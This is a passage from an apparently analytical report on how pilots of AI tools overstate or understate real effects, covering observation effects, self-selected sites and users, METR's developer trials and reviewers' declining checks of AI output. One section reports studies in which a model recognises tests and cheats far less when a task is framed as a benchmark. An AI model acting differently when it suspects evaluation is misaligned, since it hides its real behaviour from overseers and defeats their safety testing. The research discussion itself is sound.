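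Both test sets contained far more cancers than a normal day's screening, so being studied was only one of several differences from practice. A deployment pilot avoids much of this problem because it uses real patients and the usual mix of cases. Even so, being observed may be one reason AI that marks polyps during colonoscopy has often helped less in routine practice than in trials.

### How to reduce the problem

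Routinely collected data are often the cheapest way to reduce this problem. Many AI tools run inside systems that already record prescriptions, test orders and the time spent on each task. Researchers can use these records for both arms of a trial, without an observer or a survey to remind people that they are being studied. The records also continue after the pilot ends. If results fall when the project team leaves but the tool and its use stay the same, the early benefit probably depended on the study or its support.

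People's reaction to being observed may wear off quickly, so researchers can use a run-in period, in which they observe people before they start counting results. In one study in the review by McCambridge and colleagues, patients' ratings of their care rose by 13% when researchers began sitting in on consultations, and returned to the earlier level within 10 to 15 consultations. But the reaction can come back. In an intensive care unit, two announced periods of observation each raised hand hygiene by about 8 percentage points, and compliance was back near its old level during unannounced observation. A continuous run-in is therefore safer than occasional visits, each of which may set off the reaction again.

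Unannounced measurement avoids the reaction, and comparing it with announced measurement shows how large the reaction is. Staff can agree in advance to checks at unspecified times, which is easier to justify than observing them secretly. A weaker option is to hide what the study is about. In *Harti Hauora Tamariki*, a protocol for a trial of a health assessment for children in hospital in New Zealand, the researchers planned to remove the assessment tool from the ward six months before the trial started. They would then tell staff about a study, emphasising patient satisfaction and not mentioning the tool. Hiding the purpose makes it harder for people to guess what the researchers hope for, but they still know they are being watched. The paediatricians who prescribed fewer antibiotics, for example, thought they were in a study of communication.

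None of these methods removes the effect of extra support. An organisation can address this by giving the control arm equivalent attention, or by reducing support during the pilot to the level it can maintain afterwards. With enough participants, it could also follow McCarney and colleagues by randomising the tool and the amount of attention separately, which would show how much each contributes.

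### When the AI suspects a test

AI models can also behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice in 43% of its behavioural audit transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. The company acknowledges that such awareness affects its confidence in the model's safety, but *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises it for giving little indication of how much behaviour changes. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small outside experiment on Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stronger safeguards. Given a task that tempted it to cheat, the model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt described the task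 as part of a benchmark. A test that the model recognises could therefore badly understate how often it cheats in real use.

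## Who takes part in pilots, and how do later users differ?

The people in a pilot are rarely a representative sample of those who will eventually use the tool. Organisations that offer to host a pilot usually have capable staff and an interest in the technology. The people who sign up are often keener than their colleagues, and many can choose which work to try the tool on, so the tasks may be unrepresentative too. Running the pilot for longer usually doesn't solve these problems, because the participants stay the same.

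Both organisations and staff selected themselves, at least in part, into two British pilots of Microsoft's Copilot assistant. In the UK government's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment*, 20,000 employees received licences. Twelve organisations agreed to take part and each committed to at least 1,000 licences, which ruled out reluctant organisations and very small ones. One of the twelve, the Department for Business and Trade (2025), evaluated a three-month pilot with 1,000 licences. About 70% of its participants were volunteers, and the department chose the rest at random. The randomly chosen staff should resemble the whole workforce, so comparing them with the volunteers can show how much volunteering matters. But only about 300 participants consented to data analysis, according to Computing's *UK government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot reveals no clear productivity boost*. If people who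 barely used Copilot were less likely to consent, even the randomly chosen staff in the analysis were partly self-selected.

Participants also choose which tasks to use AI for, and this selection is harder to see. In the trial of two AI scribes described earlier, physicians used the scribes in about a third of their visits, and they probably favoured visits where they expected a scribe to help. If a hospital later required a scribe at every visit, the average time saved per scribed visit could fall, even with the same doctors and software.

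### Reweighting a pilot's results

Suppose enthusiasts save 15% of their working time with a tool and everyone else saves 3%. In a pilot where 80% of participants are enthusiasts, the average saving is

0.8 × 15% + 0.2 × 3% = 12.6%

If only 20% of the whole workforce are enthusiasts, the average saving after a full rollout is

0.2 × 15% + 0.8 × 3% = 5.4%

The pilot's estimate is more than double the benefit across the whole workforce, even though every measurement is accurate and nobody's saving changes over time. An analyst who knows the share of enthusiasts in the workforce can correct the error by reweighting, which means calculating the saving for each group and then averaging the two, with each group weighted by its share of the workforce.

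*Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015) formally sets out the two assumptions that reweighting needs. The first, external unconfoundedness, is that among people with the same measured characteristics, the effect doesn't depend on whether they were in the study. The second, overlap, is that the study includes some people of every relevant type. A pilot made up entirely of enthusiasts has no overlap with the rest of the workforce, so reweighting can't make its results representative of the whole workforce.

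External unconfoundedness is easy to violate. Sceptics who join a pilot may be more curious or less busy than those who stay out. If those who stayed out would save nothing, the true saving for a workforce with 20% enthusiasts would be close to 3%, and the reweighted estimate of 5.4% would be nearly twice as high. The analyst couldn't detect this from the pilot, because it has no data on anyone who stayed out. Reweighting can also fail if people affect each other's results. A struggling colleague can easily find help in a team where four out of five people are enthusiasts, but may not be able to when only one in five is.

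Even when the assumptions hold, reweighting makes the estimate less precise. In a pilot of 100 people with 80 enthusiasts, the other 20 get 80% of the weight. If results vary equally within both groups, the confidence interval becomes about 1.8 times as wide. Making up for that would take more than three times as many participants, so recruiting more sceptics at the start is much cheaper.

### Why the first sites can do better

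Allcott had unusually good data for testing whether results from early sites predict results at later ones. The US company Opower worked with electricity utilities to post households letters that gave energy-saving tips and compared their electricity use with their neighbours'. By February 2013, 111 randomised trials of these letters had covered 8.6 million households at 58 utilities. The letters were much the same everywhere, so differences in the programme are unlikely to explain much of the variation in results between sites.

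The letters cut electricity use by about 1.7% in the first ten sites and by 1.26% in the next 101. Allcott measured the effect over each site's first year, so the smaller effect at later sites couldn't have come from households having had longer to tire of the letters.

Allcott then tried to predict the later results from records on 508,000 households in the first ten sites, including their income, house size and type of heating. Reweighting these households to resemble those at the later sites produced a forecast 0.41 percentage points too high, about the same error as with no adjustment. A second method, which assumed that the effect changes linearly with each characteristic, was 0.66 points too high. Homes with electric heating had saved more in the first ten sites and were more common at the later sites (36% of homes, compared with 12%), so this method predicted larger savings at the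 later sites, but the actual savings were smaller. In a national programme, errors of this size would overstate the first year's savings by $560 million to $920 million.

The early sites differed partly because many utilities deliberately started with households that used a lot of electricity, which had more to cut, and expanded to lighter users later. On average, each new site within a utility had an effect 0.09 points smaller than the one before.

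Earlier utilities also saw larger effects for reasons that had little to do with anyone seeking them out. Utilities in richer and more environmentalist areas were more likely to adopt the programme, and their customers also responded more strongly. Investor-owned utilities tended to wait until others had shown that it worked, and their customers saved less energy, perhaps because they paid less attention to letters from the utility. Together, the utility characteristics that Allcott measured explained just under a third of the decline in the effect between earlier and later utilities, so a national forecast based on all 111 trials could still be wrong.

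An AI tool in medicine that needs good digital records, or specialists who can act on its warnings, could also work better at the hospitals that pilot it than at those that buy it later. Allcott found that US hospitals that had hosted clinical trials were larger, more urban and better equipped than those that had not, and had lower death rates from heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia. In the 1990s, two large trials of surgery on the carotid artery in the neck admitted only experienced surgeons and institutions with low death rates. After the trials showed good results, use of the operation nearly doubled, but death rates were significantly higher at hospitals outside the trials.

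Site selection can also make a pilot understate the benefit. Organisations keen to try a new tool may already have other good systems, which leave less for the tool to improve. The Kenyan clinics with regular audits and peer review, described in the previous section, may be an example.

Choosing pilot sites at random from all those that would eventually get the tool is more reliable than adjusting the data afterwards. When Allcott simulated this with the 111 sites, random selection gave better forecasts than using the same number of the earliest sites. A hospital chain or a government department can do this fairly easily because it controls its own sites. A vendor that needs each customer's agreement can't, although it could put extra effort into recruiting reluctant customers.

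### Short tests over-represent heavy users

Utilities sent Opower's letters to households without asking them first, and only about 0.6% opted out in the first year. Online A/B tests also enrol people without asking, but they include only those who visit while the test is running. The sample therefore over-represents frequent visitors, even if the company assigns every visitor at random. Sigerson and colleagues call this activity bias.

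*On Heavy-user Bias in A/B Testing* (Wang, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a website with 200 users. Half visit every day, and the other half have a 50% chance of visiting on any given day. A one-day test will include all 100 heavy users and about 50 light ones, so heavy users make up two thirds of the sample but only half of the population. If heavy users benefit more from a new feature than light users, the test will overstate its average benefit.

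Someone who visits with probability *p* each day has a probability of 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* of appearing in a test that lasts *k* days. For Wang and colleagues' light users, this is over 99% after a week, so the bias almost disappears. But a person who visits about once a month has only a 38% chance of appearing in a two-week test, and a 95% chance in a three-month one. When a site has many such people, doubling the length of the test only roughly halves the bias.

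Wang and colleagues use this pattern to correct the estimate. They recalculate the result with each day left out in turn, see how much it changes on average, and extrapolate to a test of unlimited length. In a simulated two-week test, the ordinary estimate was about 7% too high, and the correction removed nearly all of the error. When they added a novelty effect to the simulation, the correction removed only about two thirds of the error. The method assumes that the new feature doesn't change how often people visit, which would be a poor assumption for a chatbot designed to bring people back.

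An employer can avoid much of this bias by counting everyone it offered the tool, including those who never opened it. A public website often has no complete list of its eventual users. Sigerson and colleagues point out that a short test may contain no data on people who were inactive while it ran or who join later. Estimating the long-run effect on these people requires assumptions that can't be checked with the test's data.

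### When the keenest users stay away

Enthusiasts can also decline to join a study that requires them to give up the tool for some of their work. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, had this problem when it tried to repeat a trial with software developers.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the original trial, in which 16 developers earned $150 an hour working on 246 real tasks in their own projects. The developers listed the tasks in advance, and the researchers randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still thought it had saved 20%.

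The result is credible for these developers and tasks, but both were unusual. The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and AI tended to slow them down more on tasks they knew well. The researchers asked them to submit tasks that would take no more than two hours, so the tasks were smaller than their usual work. Becker and colleagues also warned that people who relied heavily on AI might not want to take part. No one gave this reason during recruitment, but one participant later said they probably wouldn't join another such study because they didn't want to do half their work without AI.

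This had become a serious problem by the next study, which METR (2026) began in August 2025 with newer AI tools. METR collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the original trial.

| Study and developers | Change in task time when AI was allowed | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Later study, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
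| Later study, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The new estimates suggest that AI had begun to save time, but both intervals include zero effect. METR considered the results an unreliable guide to the true effect, mainly because more developers were refusing to take part if they had to work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it.

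Randomisation can't correct for tasks that developers never submit. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take the same time without AI. AI would save 10% of the time on six tasks and 60% on four, for an average saving of 30%. If the developer withholds the four tasks where AI helps most, even a perfectly run trial will find a saving of only 10%.

Some developers were also less likely to finish tasks after learning that they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. This can bias the comparison even among submitted tasks. If developers abandon the hardest tasks in the group without AI, the tasks left in that group will be easier on average, and AI will look less helpful than it is. Some tasks in the original trial also went unfinished, but developers who finished everything were still 21% slower with AI.

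METR also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour for the later study. It thinks developers avoided the study mainly because they expected more from AI, but that the lower pay probably contributed. The rise in refusals is therefore not a reliable measure of how much more useful AI had become. Task times were also hard to measure, because some developers ran several AI agents at once or did other work while waiting for one.

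METR believes its later estimates probably understate the benefit because developers withheld the tasks where they expected AI to help most. This is plausible, but the original trial showed that such expectations can be badly wrong. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, offers some evidence that developers' expectations were informative in the later study. AI reduced completion time by 12% on tasks where developers had predicted it would save at least an hour, compared with 5% on other tasks. TFD chose the one-hour cutoff after trying others, partly because it produced a larger difference, so the true gap may be smaller.

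TFD also estimated how much selection could matter. The average saving in the available data was 6%, and the largest for any one developer was 25%. If half of the tasks and developers were missing, and AI helped the missing ones about as much as the highest estimates in the data, the average would rise to 20%. TFD's assumptions deliberately favour a large saving, and reanalysing the data cannot show what happened on tasks that nobody recorded.

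### When AI changes which tasks people do

People may also take on different work once a tool makes some tasks faster. In a note on how this affects productivity estimates, METR (2026) distinguishes the speedup on old tasks from the speedup on new ones. The first is how many times faster people could do their pre-AI work with AI, and the second is how many times longer their current work would take without it.

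Suppose a developer used to spend 30 hours a week on design, where AI doesn't help, and 10 hours on data dashboards, which AI makes five times faster. With AI, the same work takes 30 + 2 = 32 hours, so the speedup on old tasks is 40/32, or 1.25. Because dashboards are now much quicker to build, the developer starts spending 15 hours a week on them and 25 on design. Without AI, this new mix of work would take 25 + 75 = 100 hours, so the speedup on new tasks is 100/40, or 2.5.

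Under some simplifying assumptions, METR shows that the increase in the value of the work lies between the two figures. The developer in this example produces between 1.25 and 2.5 times as much value in the same time, because many of the extra dashboards weren't worth building before. A pilot that uses a fixed list of old tasks will therefore tend to understate the long-run benefit, while one that measures only the tasks people choose once they have AI will tend to overstate it.

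### Other ways to measure the effect on developers

METR has proposed several alternatives to its study design, but most of them replace one kind of selection with another or measure something different. More people could be willing to follow the rules in shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, but these would reveal less about how people use AI once their habits have settled. Giving everyone the same tasks would stop developers from withholding some, but the tasks might not resemble their real work. Randomising developers instead of tasks would remove much of the reason to withhold tasks, but fewer AI enthusiasts might take part if they risked losing AI altogether, and the estimate would be less precise.

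METR also plans to study records of how developers use AI, test what AI agents can do on their own, and use questionnaires. Usage records cover far more people, but those who use AI heavily may differ from those who don't in many other ways. Tests of AI agents avoid the problem of recruiting developers, but they don't directly measure how much AI helps a person.

Surveys don't require anyone to give up AI, but the people who answer them may still be unrepresentative. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, only about 2% of the people it emailed responded. The median respondent said AI made their work three times faster, but median estimates of the increase in value were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times depending on the question. People who used AI more reported larger gains in value. They may really benefit more, but if they were also more likely to respond, the survey would overstate the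 benefit for technical workers in general.

Researchers could check such answers by running a trial in which one group works without AI. But METR expects these trials may become more expensive, because doing the same work without AI will take increasingly more effort than doing it with AI.

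## Do people check AI output less as they get used to it?

Many AI tools depend on a person to catch their mistakes. A doctor reads the note an AI scribe drafted, and a programmer reviews AI-written code before it goes into a product. A short pilot measures results while this checking is still new. If people later check less carefully, more mistakes will get through, and the long-run effect will be worse than the pilot suggested, even if the software stays the same. But people may also check less because they have learned that the tool is reliable, and then the time they save could be worth more than the few extra mistakes.

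### Four reasons why checking declines

A vigilance decrement occurs when people get worse at detecting rare signals as they keep watch continuously for minutes or hours. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied this by asking volunteers to watch a pointer move around a blank dial in equal steps for two hours and report when it occasionally jumped twice as far. They began to miss more of the jumps within the first half hour. Rest restores performance, so the decrement depends on how long someone has been watching that day, not on how many months they have had the tool. AHRQ, the US government's agency for healthcare research, uses the term more loosely to describe clinicians who grow less watchful because an AI model rarely makes mistakes.

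Habituation means that people respond less to the same kind of prompt or output as they see it repeatedly over weeks or months. A night's sleep doesn't undo it, and it can happen even if the prompts stay just as important.

Automation bias means accepting a machine's output instead of checking for oneself, including when the output is wrong. It can happen on the first day, because people are tempted to skip the work of finding an answer when one is already on the screen. A pilot will therefore capture some automation bias, but not any increase after the pilot ends.

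Justified trust is a sensible response to evidence. Suppose a check takes 5 minutes and finds 90% of errors, and each missed error takes 4 hours to put right. A check then saves time on average only if the AI's error rate is above

5 / (0.9 × 240) = 2.3%

A user who has good evidence that the tool errs in 1% of cases is right to stop checking if a missed error wastes little time. If a missed error wastes 100 hours, checking is worthwhile whenever the error rate is above about 0.09%, so the same user should keep checking.

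| Process | Approval rate | Effort spent checking | Share of errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vigilance decrement | Rises during a session, recovers after rest | Often falls during a session | Falls during a session, recovers after rest |
| Habituation | Rises over weeks or months, even if the AI is no better | Falls over the same period | Falls, including for serious errors |
| Automation bias | Can be too high from the first day | Low wherever the AI supplies an answer | Lower than if people did their own check |
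| Justified trust | Rises as the AI improves | Falls mostly where errors are rare or cheap | Can fall for minor errors, but stays high for serious ones |

People approve more AI output and put less effort into checking it both when they become habituated and when their trust is justified, so we can't tell the two apart from approval and effort alone. They differ in which errors people miss and how much harm those errors cause.

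### Missed errors and approval rates

The number of errors that get past a reviewer is

missed errors = cases × AI error rate × (1 − catch rate)

Suppose an AI tool handles 10,000 cases and gets 200 (2%) wrong. Reviewers who catch 90% of the errors miss 20. If their catch rate falls to 60%, they miss 80. The table also shows what happens if the AI's error rate halves, assuming that reviewers never reject a correct output.

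| | AI error rate | Catch rate | Approval rate | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2% | 90% | 98.2% | 20 |
| Checking weakens | 2% | 60% | 98.8% | 80 |
| AI improves | 1% | 90% | 99.1% | 10 |
| Both | 1% | 60% | 99.4% | 40 |

If the AI makes half as many errors but checking also weakens, reviewers miss 40 errors, twice as many as at the start. The AI's error rate would have to fall to 0.5%, a quarter of its original level, to bring missed errors back to 20.

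Approval rates give almost no indication of whether checking has weakened or the AI has improved. They rise by 0.6 percentage points when checking weakens and missed errors quadruple, and by 0.9 points when the AI improves and missed errors halve. A given drop in the catch rate also has a larger proportional effect when checking starts out good. A 10-point drop doubles the number of missed errors if the catch rate starts at 90%, but raises it by only a fifth if it starts at 50%.

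Weaker checking can make the tool look more reliable. In the example, reviewers find 1.8 errors per 100 cases at the start and 1.2 once their checking has weakened. They could conclude that the AI now makes a third fewer mistakes and check even less as a result, although it makes just as many as before. To measure the catch rate, an organisation needs to find out how many errors its reviewers miss, for example by having a second expert re-examine a sample or by planting known errors.

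### A study of code review

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined how programmers reviewed code written by AI agents such as GitHub Copilot and Devin. They used data from GitHub, a website where programmers share code and propose changes to each other's projects. The main analysis covers 11,429 reviews made over up to seven months by 400 people, who each reviewed at least ten AI-written changes.

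Yu and colleagues ordered the reviews by how much experience each reviewer had with AI-written changes, then divided them into ten equal groups. Reviewers approved 27.9% of changes in the first group and 42.4% in the last. The share of reviews that asked for changes halved, from 11.2% to 5.6%. Reviewers also left 22% fewer comments on particular lines of code, down from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

Comparing the first and second halves of each person's reviews shows a smaller rise in approval, from 30.1% to 36.8%, because each half averages over many levels of experience. Approval rose for 52% of reviewers, fell for 28% and stayed the same for 20%.

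Approval stayed between 27% and 30% for the first four deciles of reviews, then rose unevenly and was highest in the last. A pilot that covered only the first 40% of these reviews would have found almost no trend. Approval showed no sign of levelling off by the end of the study, so it could eventually settle even higher.

The reviewers may have become more lenient in general. To test this, Yu and colleagues collected reviews of human-written changes in the same projects. In January 2025, reviewers approved 30.7% of AI-written changes and 37.8% of human-written ones. By June, approval of human-written changes had fallen to 29.1%, about 10 points below approval of AI-written ones. General leniency would have raised both rates. However, the comparison is by calendar month rather than by each reviewer's experience, and only some of the reviewers appear in both datasets.

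Yu and colleagues think habituation best explains the rise in approvals, mainly because the reviewers who approved more also commented less. They argue that reviewers with justified trust would approve more code but inspect it just as closely. Among reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than 10 points, comments fell by an average of 0.48 per review, while reviewers with stable approval rates commented about as much as before.

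But comments are a poor measure of how closely someone has read the code. Reviewers often comment because they have found a problem, so if the code got better, equally careful reviewers would approve more and comment less. Better code would also produce the largest drop in comments among the reviewers whose approvals rose most. The study does not directly measure code quality, and all four main AI agents received updates during 2025.

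Some other evidence counts against better code being the whole explanation. If the agents were steadily improving, approval should have depended on the date. When Yu and colleagues modelled each reviewer's decisions using both the date and the reviewer's experience, experience predicted approval and the date added little. However, the median reviewer made only 17 reviews, and a person's experience always increases with the date, so the models can't separate the two well. Experienced reviewers may also have learned which tasks to give the agents, and so received better code even if the agents didn't change.

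The evidence from review times is also inconclusive. The median wait between a programmer submitting an AI-written change and the reviewer responding rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but most of that wait could be time in a queue. Yu and colleagues suspect that growing workloads left changes waiting longer and made reviewers inspect them more briefly. The results could plausibly reflect habituation, but we can't tell from them whether reviewers let more bugs through.

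### Approving a coding agent's actions

Programmers also supervise AI agents while the agents work. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked for permission before each action by default, but users could choose to approve all actions automatically. Anthropic compared new and experienced users in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 previous sessions did so in more than 40%.

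Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from checking each step beforehand, which leaves little reason to interrupt, to letting the agent run and stepping in when something goes wrong. The second strategy would be a reasonable way to supervise a reliable agent. Because users may replace one kind of checking with another, a fall in the first kind can overstate the fall in supervision as a whole.

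The figures don't show whether the new strategy catches as many mistakes. Only 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical information or corrections. Others happened because the agent was slow or stuck, or because the user had already received enough help. Stepping in afterwards also works badly for actions that can't be undone, such as deleting the only copy of a file.

Selection could also explain part of the difference, since people who reach 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start. Anthropic notes that part of the rise in automatic approval may come from users changing the default to suit themselves as they learn the product. They might have chosen automatic approval on the first day if they had known about it.

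People who approve each action by hand don't necessarily check it carefully. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which users who face repeated requests stop giving them close attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests. Most requests were probably harmless, so this figure alone is weak evidence of carelessness. The same users rejected 39% of the plans the agent asked them to approve, which suggests that they saved their attention for larger decisions.

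To test whether people would notice a dangerous request, a research company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

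This drop resembles a vigilance decrement, because it happened within a single session. Part of it could also be selection, if the testers who clicked through requests fastest were the most likely to reach 50 of them. Most of the problem was there from the beginning, since the share of dangerous commands that testers let through started at 83% and rose to 95%. A short pilot could have revealed such poor checking on its first day, but only if it measured errors caught and not just approvals.

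Anthropic published the results to support replacing most permission requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that human review works badly. The testers were also not working on their own projects and had less to lose from a mistake than ordinary users. People protecting their own files may therefore have a higher catch rate.

### Alert fatigue in medicine

Medicine has much longer records of how people respond to repeated computer output. For decades, hospital software has warned doctors about drug allergies or reminded them to offer a vaccine. Most of these alerts follow fixed rules rather than using AI, but they raise the same problem of keeping people's attention. Doctors ignore or override most of them. Researchers often call a decline in doctors' responses "alert fatigue", though they disagree about whether it comes from long exposure or from too many alerts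 at once.

*Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts* (Embi and Leonard, 2012) provides some of the clearest evidence that people respond to alerts less the longer they receive them. The study followed 178 physicians randomly assigned to receive alerts about patients who might be suitable for a clinical trial. Response rates fell by 2.7% with each successive period of the study and were still between 30% and 40% after 36 weeks.

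The decline was so gradual that a short pilot could badly understate it. According to a later summary of the study, the response rate fell from about 50% to about 35%. If it fell at a constant proportional rate, an eight-week pilot would have measured an average of about 48%, and its confidence interval might well have included no decline.

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) set out to separate the effects of repeated exposure from those of overload. It analysed more than a million reminders and 300,000 drug alerts that 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York received over three and a half years. A clinician's likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by 30% for each additional reminder per visit, and by 10% for every 5-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one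 about the same patient.

The study found no general decline in acceptance with exposure. Of six newly introduced reminders, only the one for flu vaccination in people over 65 had an early peak in acceptance followed by a drop, probably because patients who came late in the season had already been vaccinated elsewhere. Acceptance of two others rose slowly for six months and then declined slowly, and the remaining three had no clear pattern.

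The clinicians in this study were already receiving a median of more than 4,000 reminders a year, so they may have been used to reminders before the new ones arrived. Ancker and colleagues acknowledge that this could have hidden an effect. Their result is still a good reason not to assume that attention always fades. If overload is the main cause of inattention, a pilot of one alert can look better than the eventual rollout because the organisation later adds more alerts, not because users tire of the first one.

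Cha, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate*, tracked 2.7 million medication alerts to 993 doctors at a Seoul hospital for 18 months after it introduced a new record system. The alerts appeared as text beside the prescription and didn't interrupt the doctor's work. The override rate began to rise at around month 12, and its average was 4.9 percentage points higher in the last six months than in the first twelve. A year-long pilot would have ended just as the rise began.

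The rise in overrides was larger among doctors who received more alerts, as we would expect if doctors were getting used to them. But the whole hospital adopted the system at the same time, so something else that changed in the summer of 2017 could have caused the rise. Cha and colleagues, however, report only minor revisions to the software and its database.

*Rising drug allergy alert overrides in electronic health records* (Topaz, Seger and colleagues) has the longest record, covering 611,192 drug allergy alerts at two Boston hospitals over ten years. Clinicians overrode 83.3% of the alerts in 2004 and 87.6% in 2013, so the share they acted on fell by about a quarter, from 16.7% to 12.4%. In an earlier series cited in *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* (Légat, Van Laere and colleagues, 2018), the override rate rose from 68.6% in 2001 to 81.2% in 2006, but the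 series contained only 105 alerts in the first year and 420 in the last.

These figures cover whole hospitals and don't track individuals. Many doctors who worked in Boston in 2013 would not have been there in 2004, and the mix of alerts was probably changing too. Opioids and related painkillers accounted for 48% of alerts over the decade, compared with 39% at one of the hospitals in 2002, and clinicians overrode these alerts more often than most. A shift toward these alerts could have increased overrides even if no doctor became less attentive.

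Clinicians can also have good reasons to dismiss repeated alerts. They overrode 77.4% of first-time alerts and 89.7% of repeats, but a doctor who has already confirmed that a patient tolerates a drug learns nothing from the same warning a week later. About half of the stated reasons for overrides were that the patient had taken the drug before without trouble. In another study, summarised by the US patient safety website AHRQ PSNet, clinicians overrode about 80% of drug allergy warnings, and independent reviewers judged more than 96% of those overrides appropriate.

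Override rates can therefore be very high without much harm. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) reports that clinicians at one US medical centre overrode 98.9% of 101,492 drug allergy alerts in 2023. Only 9.7% of the alerts involved an exact match between the prescribed drug and the recorded allergy. But clinicians who are right to dismiss nearly every alert may also dismiss the rare important one. Clinicians in Boston overrode 74.1% of exact-match alerts where the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening. Some of those allergy records were surely wrong, but we can't tell how many from the override rate.

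### Drivers of partly automated cars

Drivers of partly automated cars have a similar checking task. Pilot Assist, a system in some Volvo cars, keeps the car in its lane and at a safe distance from the one ahead, but the driver must watch the road and take over when it fails. In *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021) lent ten volunteers cars with this system and filmed them driving. Over the four weeks, drivers using the system became more likely to handle a phone or take both hands off the wheel.

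*Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed these ten drivers as group A and added two more groups. It measured the share of time drivers spent on distracting activities that needed their eyes and hands, such as using a phone, eating or grooming.

| Group | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Manual driving, weeks 1–2 | Manual driving, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
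| A (10 drivers) | 5.7% | 18.8% | 12.1% | 16.8% |
| B (10 drivers) | 7.4% | 24.7% | 12.8% | 9.6% |
| C (9 drivers) | 31.8% | 33.7% | 15.2% | 18.7% |

If the trial had lasted only two weeks, groups A and B would have appeared less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it. In the next two weeks, group A was slightly more distracted with the system on than off, and group B was more than twice as distracted. Group C was about twice as distracted with it on from the start.

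Some of these figures are based on very little footage. In weeks three and four, the analysis included only 1.0 hour of Pilot Assist driving for all of group A and 0.6 hours for group B. The odds of distraction with Pilot Assist rose by a factor of 3.3 in group A (95% confidence interval 0.96 to 11.2) and 4.4 in group B (1.2 to 15.8), so the direction is fairly credible but the size is very uncertain. The share of time group A drove with both hands off the wheel rose from 0.5% to 6.2%, a statistically significant increase. Group B kept their hands on the wheel almost constantly throughout.

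Drivers in group C may have adapted too quickly for a comparison of two-week periods to detect the change. They used Pilot Assist for an average of two hours each in the first two weeks of analysed footage, while drivers in groups A and B averaged less than 20 minutes each over the whole month. If adaptation depends on hours of use, group C could have adapted as much within days as the other groups did in a month. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (2025) suggests that heavy use on roads where the system works well may have led group C to become distracted sooner.

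Other differences could also explain the gap. Volvo updated the software between the groups, and group C's training emphasised the system's benefits, while the other groups heard more about its limits. Group C was more distracted than group B during manual driving, so its drivers may have been more easily distracted in general. The trial measured attention, not crashes or missed hazards, so some of the added distraction could have occurred when drivers correctly judged that the road was safe.

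### What makes people start checking again

Noticing a mistake can lead people to check AI output more carefully again. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI. Some said they had stopped checking closely after repeated successes. One began verifying answers again after the AI cited an article that didn't exist. The interviews couldn't establish how long people stay more careful after such a mistake.

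Dissanayake and colleagues gave 36 people programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes made mistakes. Participants readily noticed faulty code when it visibly failed a test, but often missed defects that the available tests didn't catch, even though they were confident in their checking. They tended to run general checks that couldn't have revealed the particular defect. The experiment shows how people miss errors, but it didn't follow them over months, so it doesn't show whether they miss more with experience.

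These results suggest that users may check output more effectively during a pilot of an early, unreliable version of a tool than they will later. Frequent obvious mistakes remind users to stay alert. If the vendor fixes those mistakes but leaves the subtle ones, users will get fewer reminders, and a larger share of the remaining errors will be the kind they tend to miss.

Organisations can try to keep reviewers attentive in other ways. Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers and re-examining long runs of approvals by the same person, while Ancker and colleagues suggest cutting repeated alerts about the same patient. Neither study tested its proposal. Such measures also depend on reviewers still being able to recognise a mistake when they look for one, and they may lose some of that ability if the AI has been doing the work for years.

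## Do people lose skills the AI now exercises for them?

People who stop practising a task may get worse at it. An ordinary pilot can't detect this, because it measures how well they work with the AI switched on. Suppose a doctor notices 70% of the polyps in a patient's bowel unaided, and an AI system marks 80% of polyps, whether or not the doctor would have noticed them. If the doctor accepts every correct mark, the share they find together is

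share found = 1 − (1 − 0.7) × (1 − 0.8) = 94%

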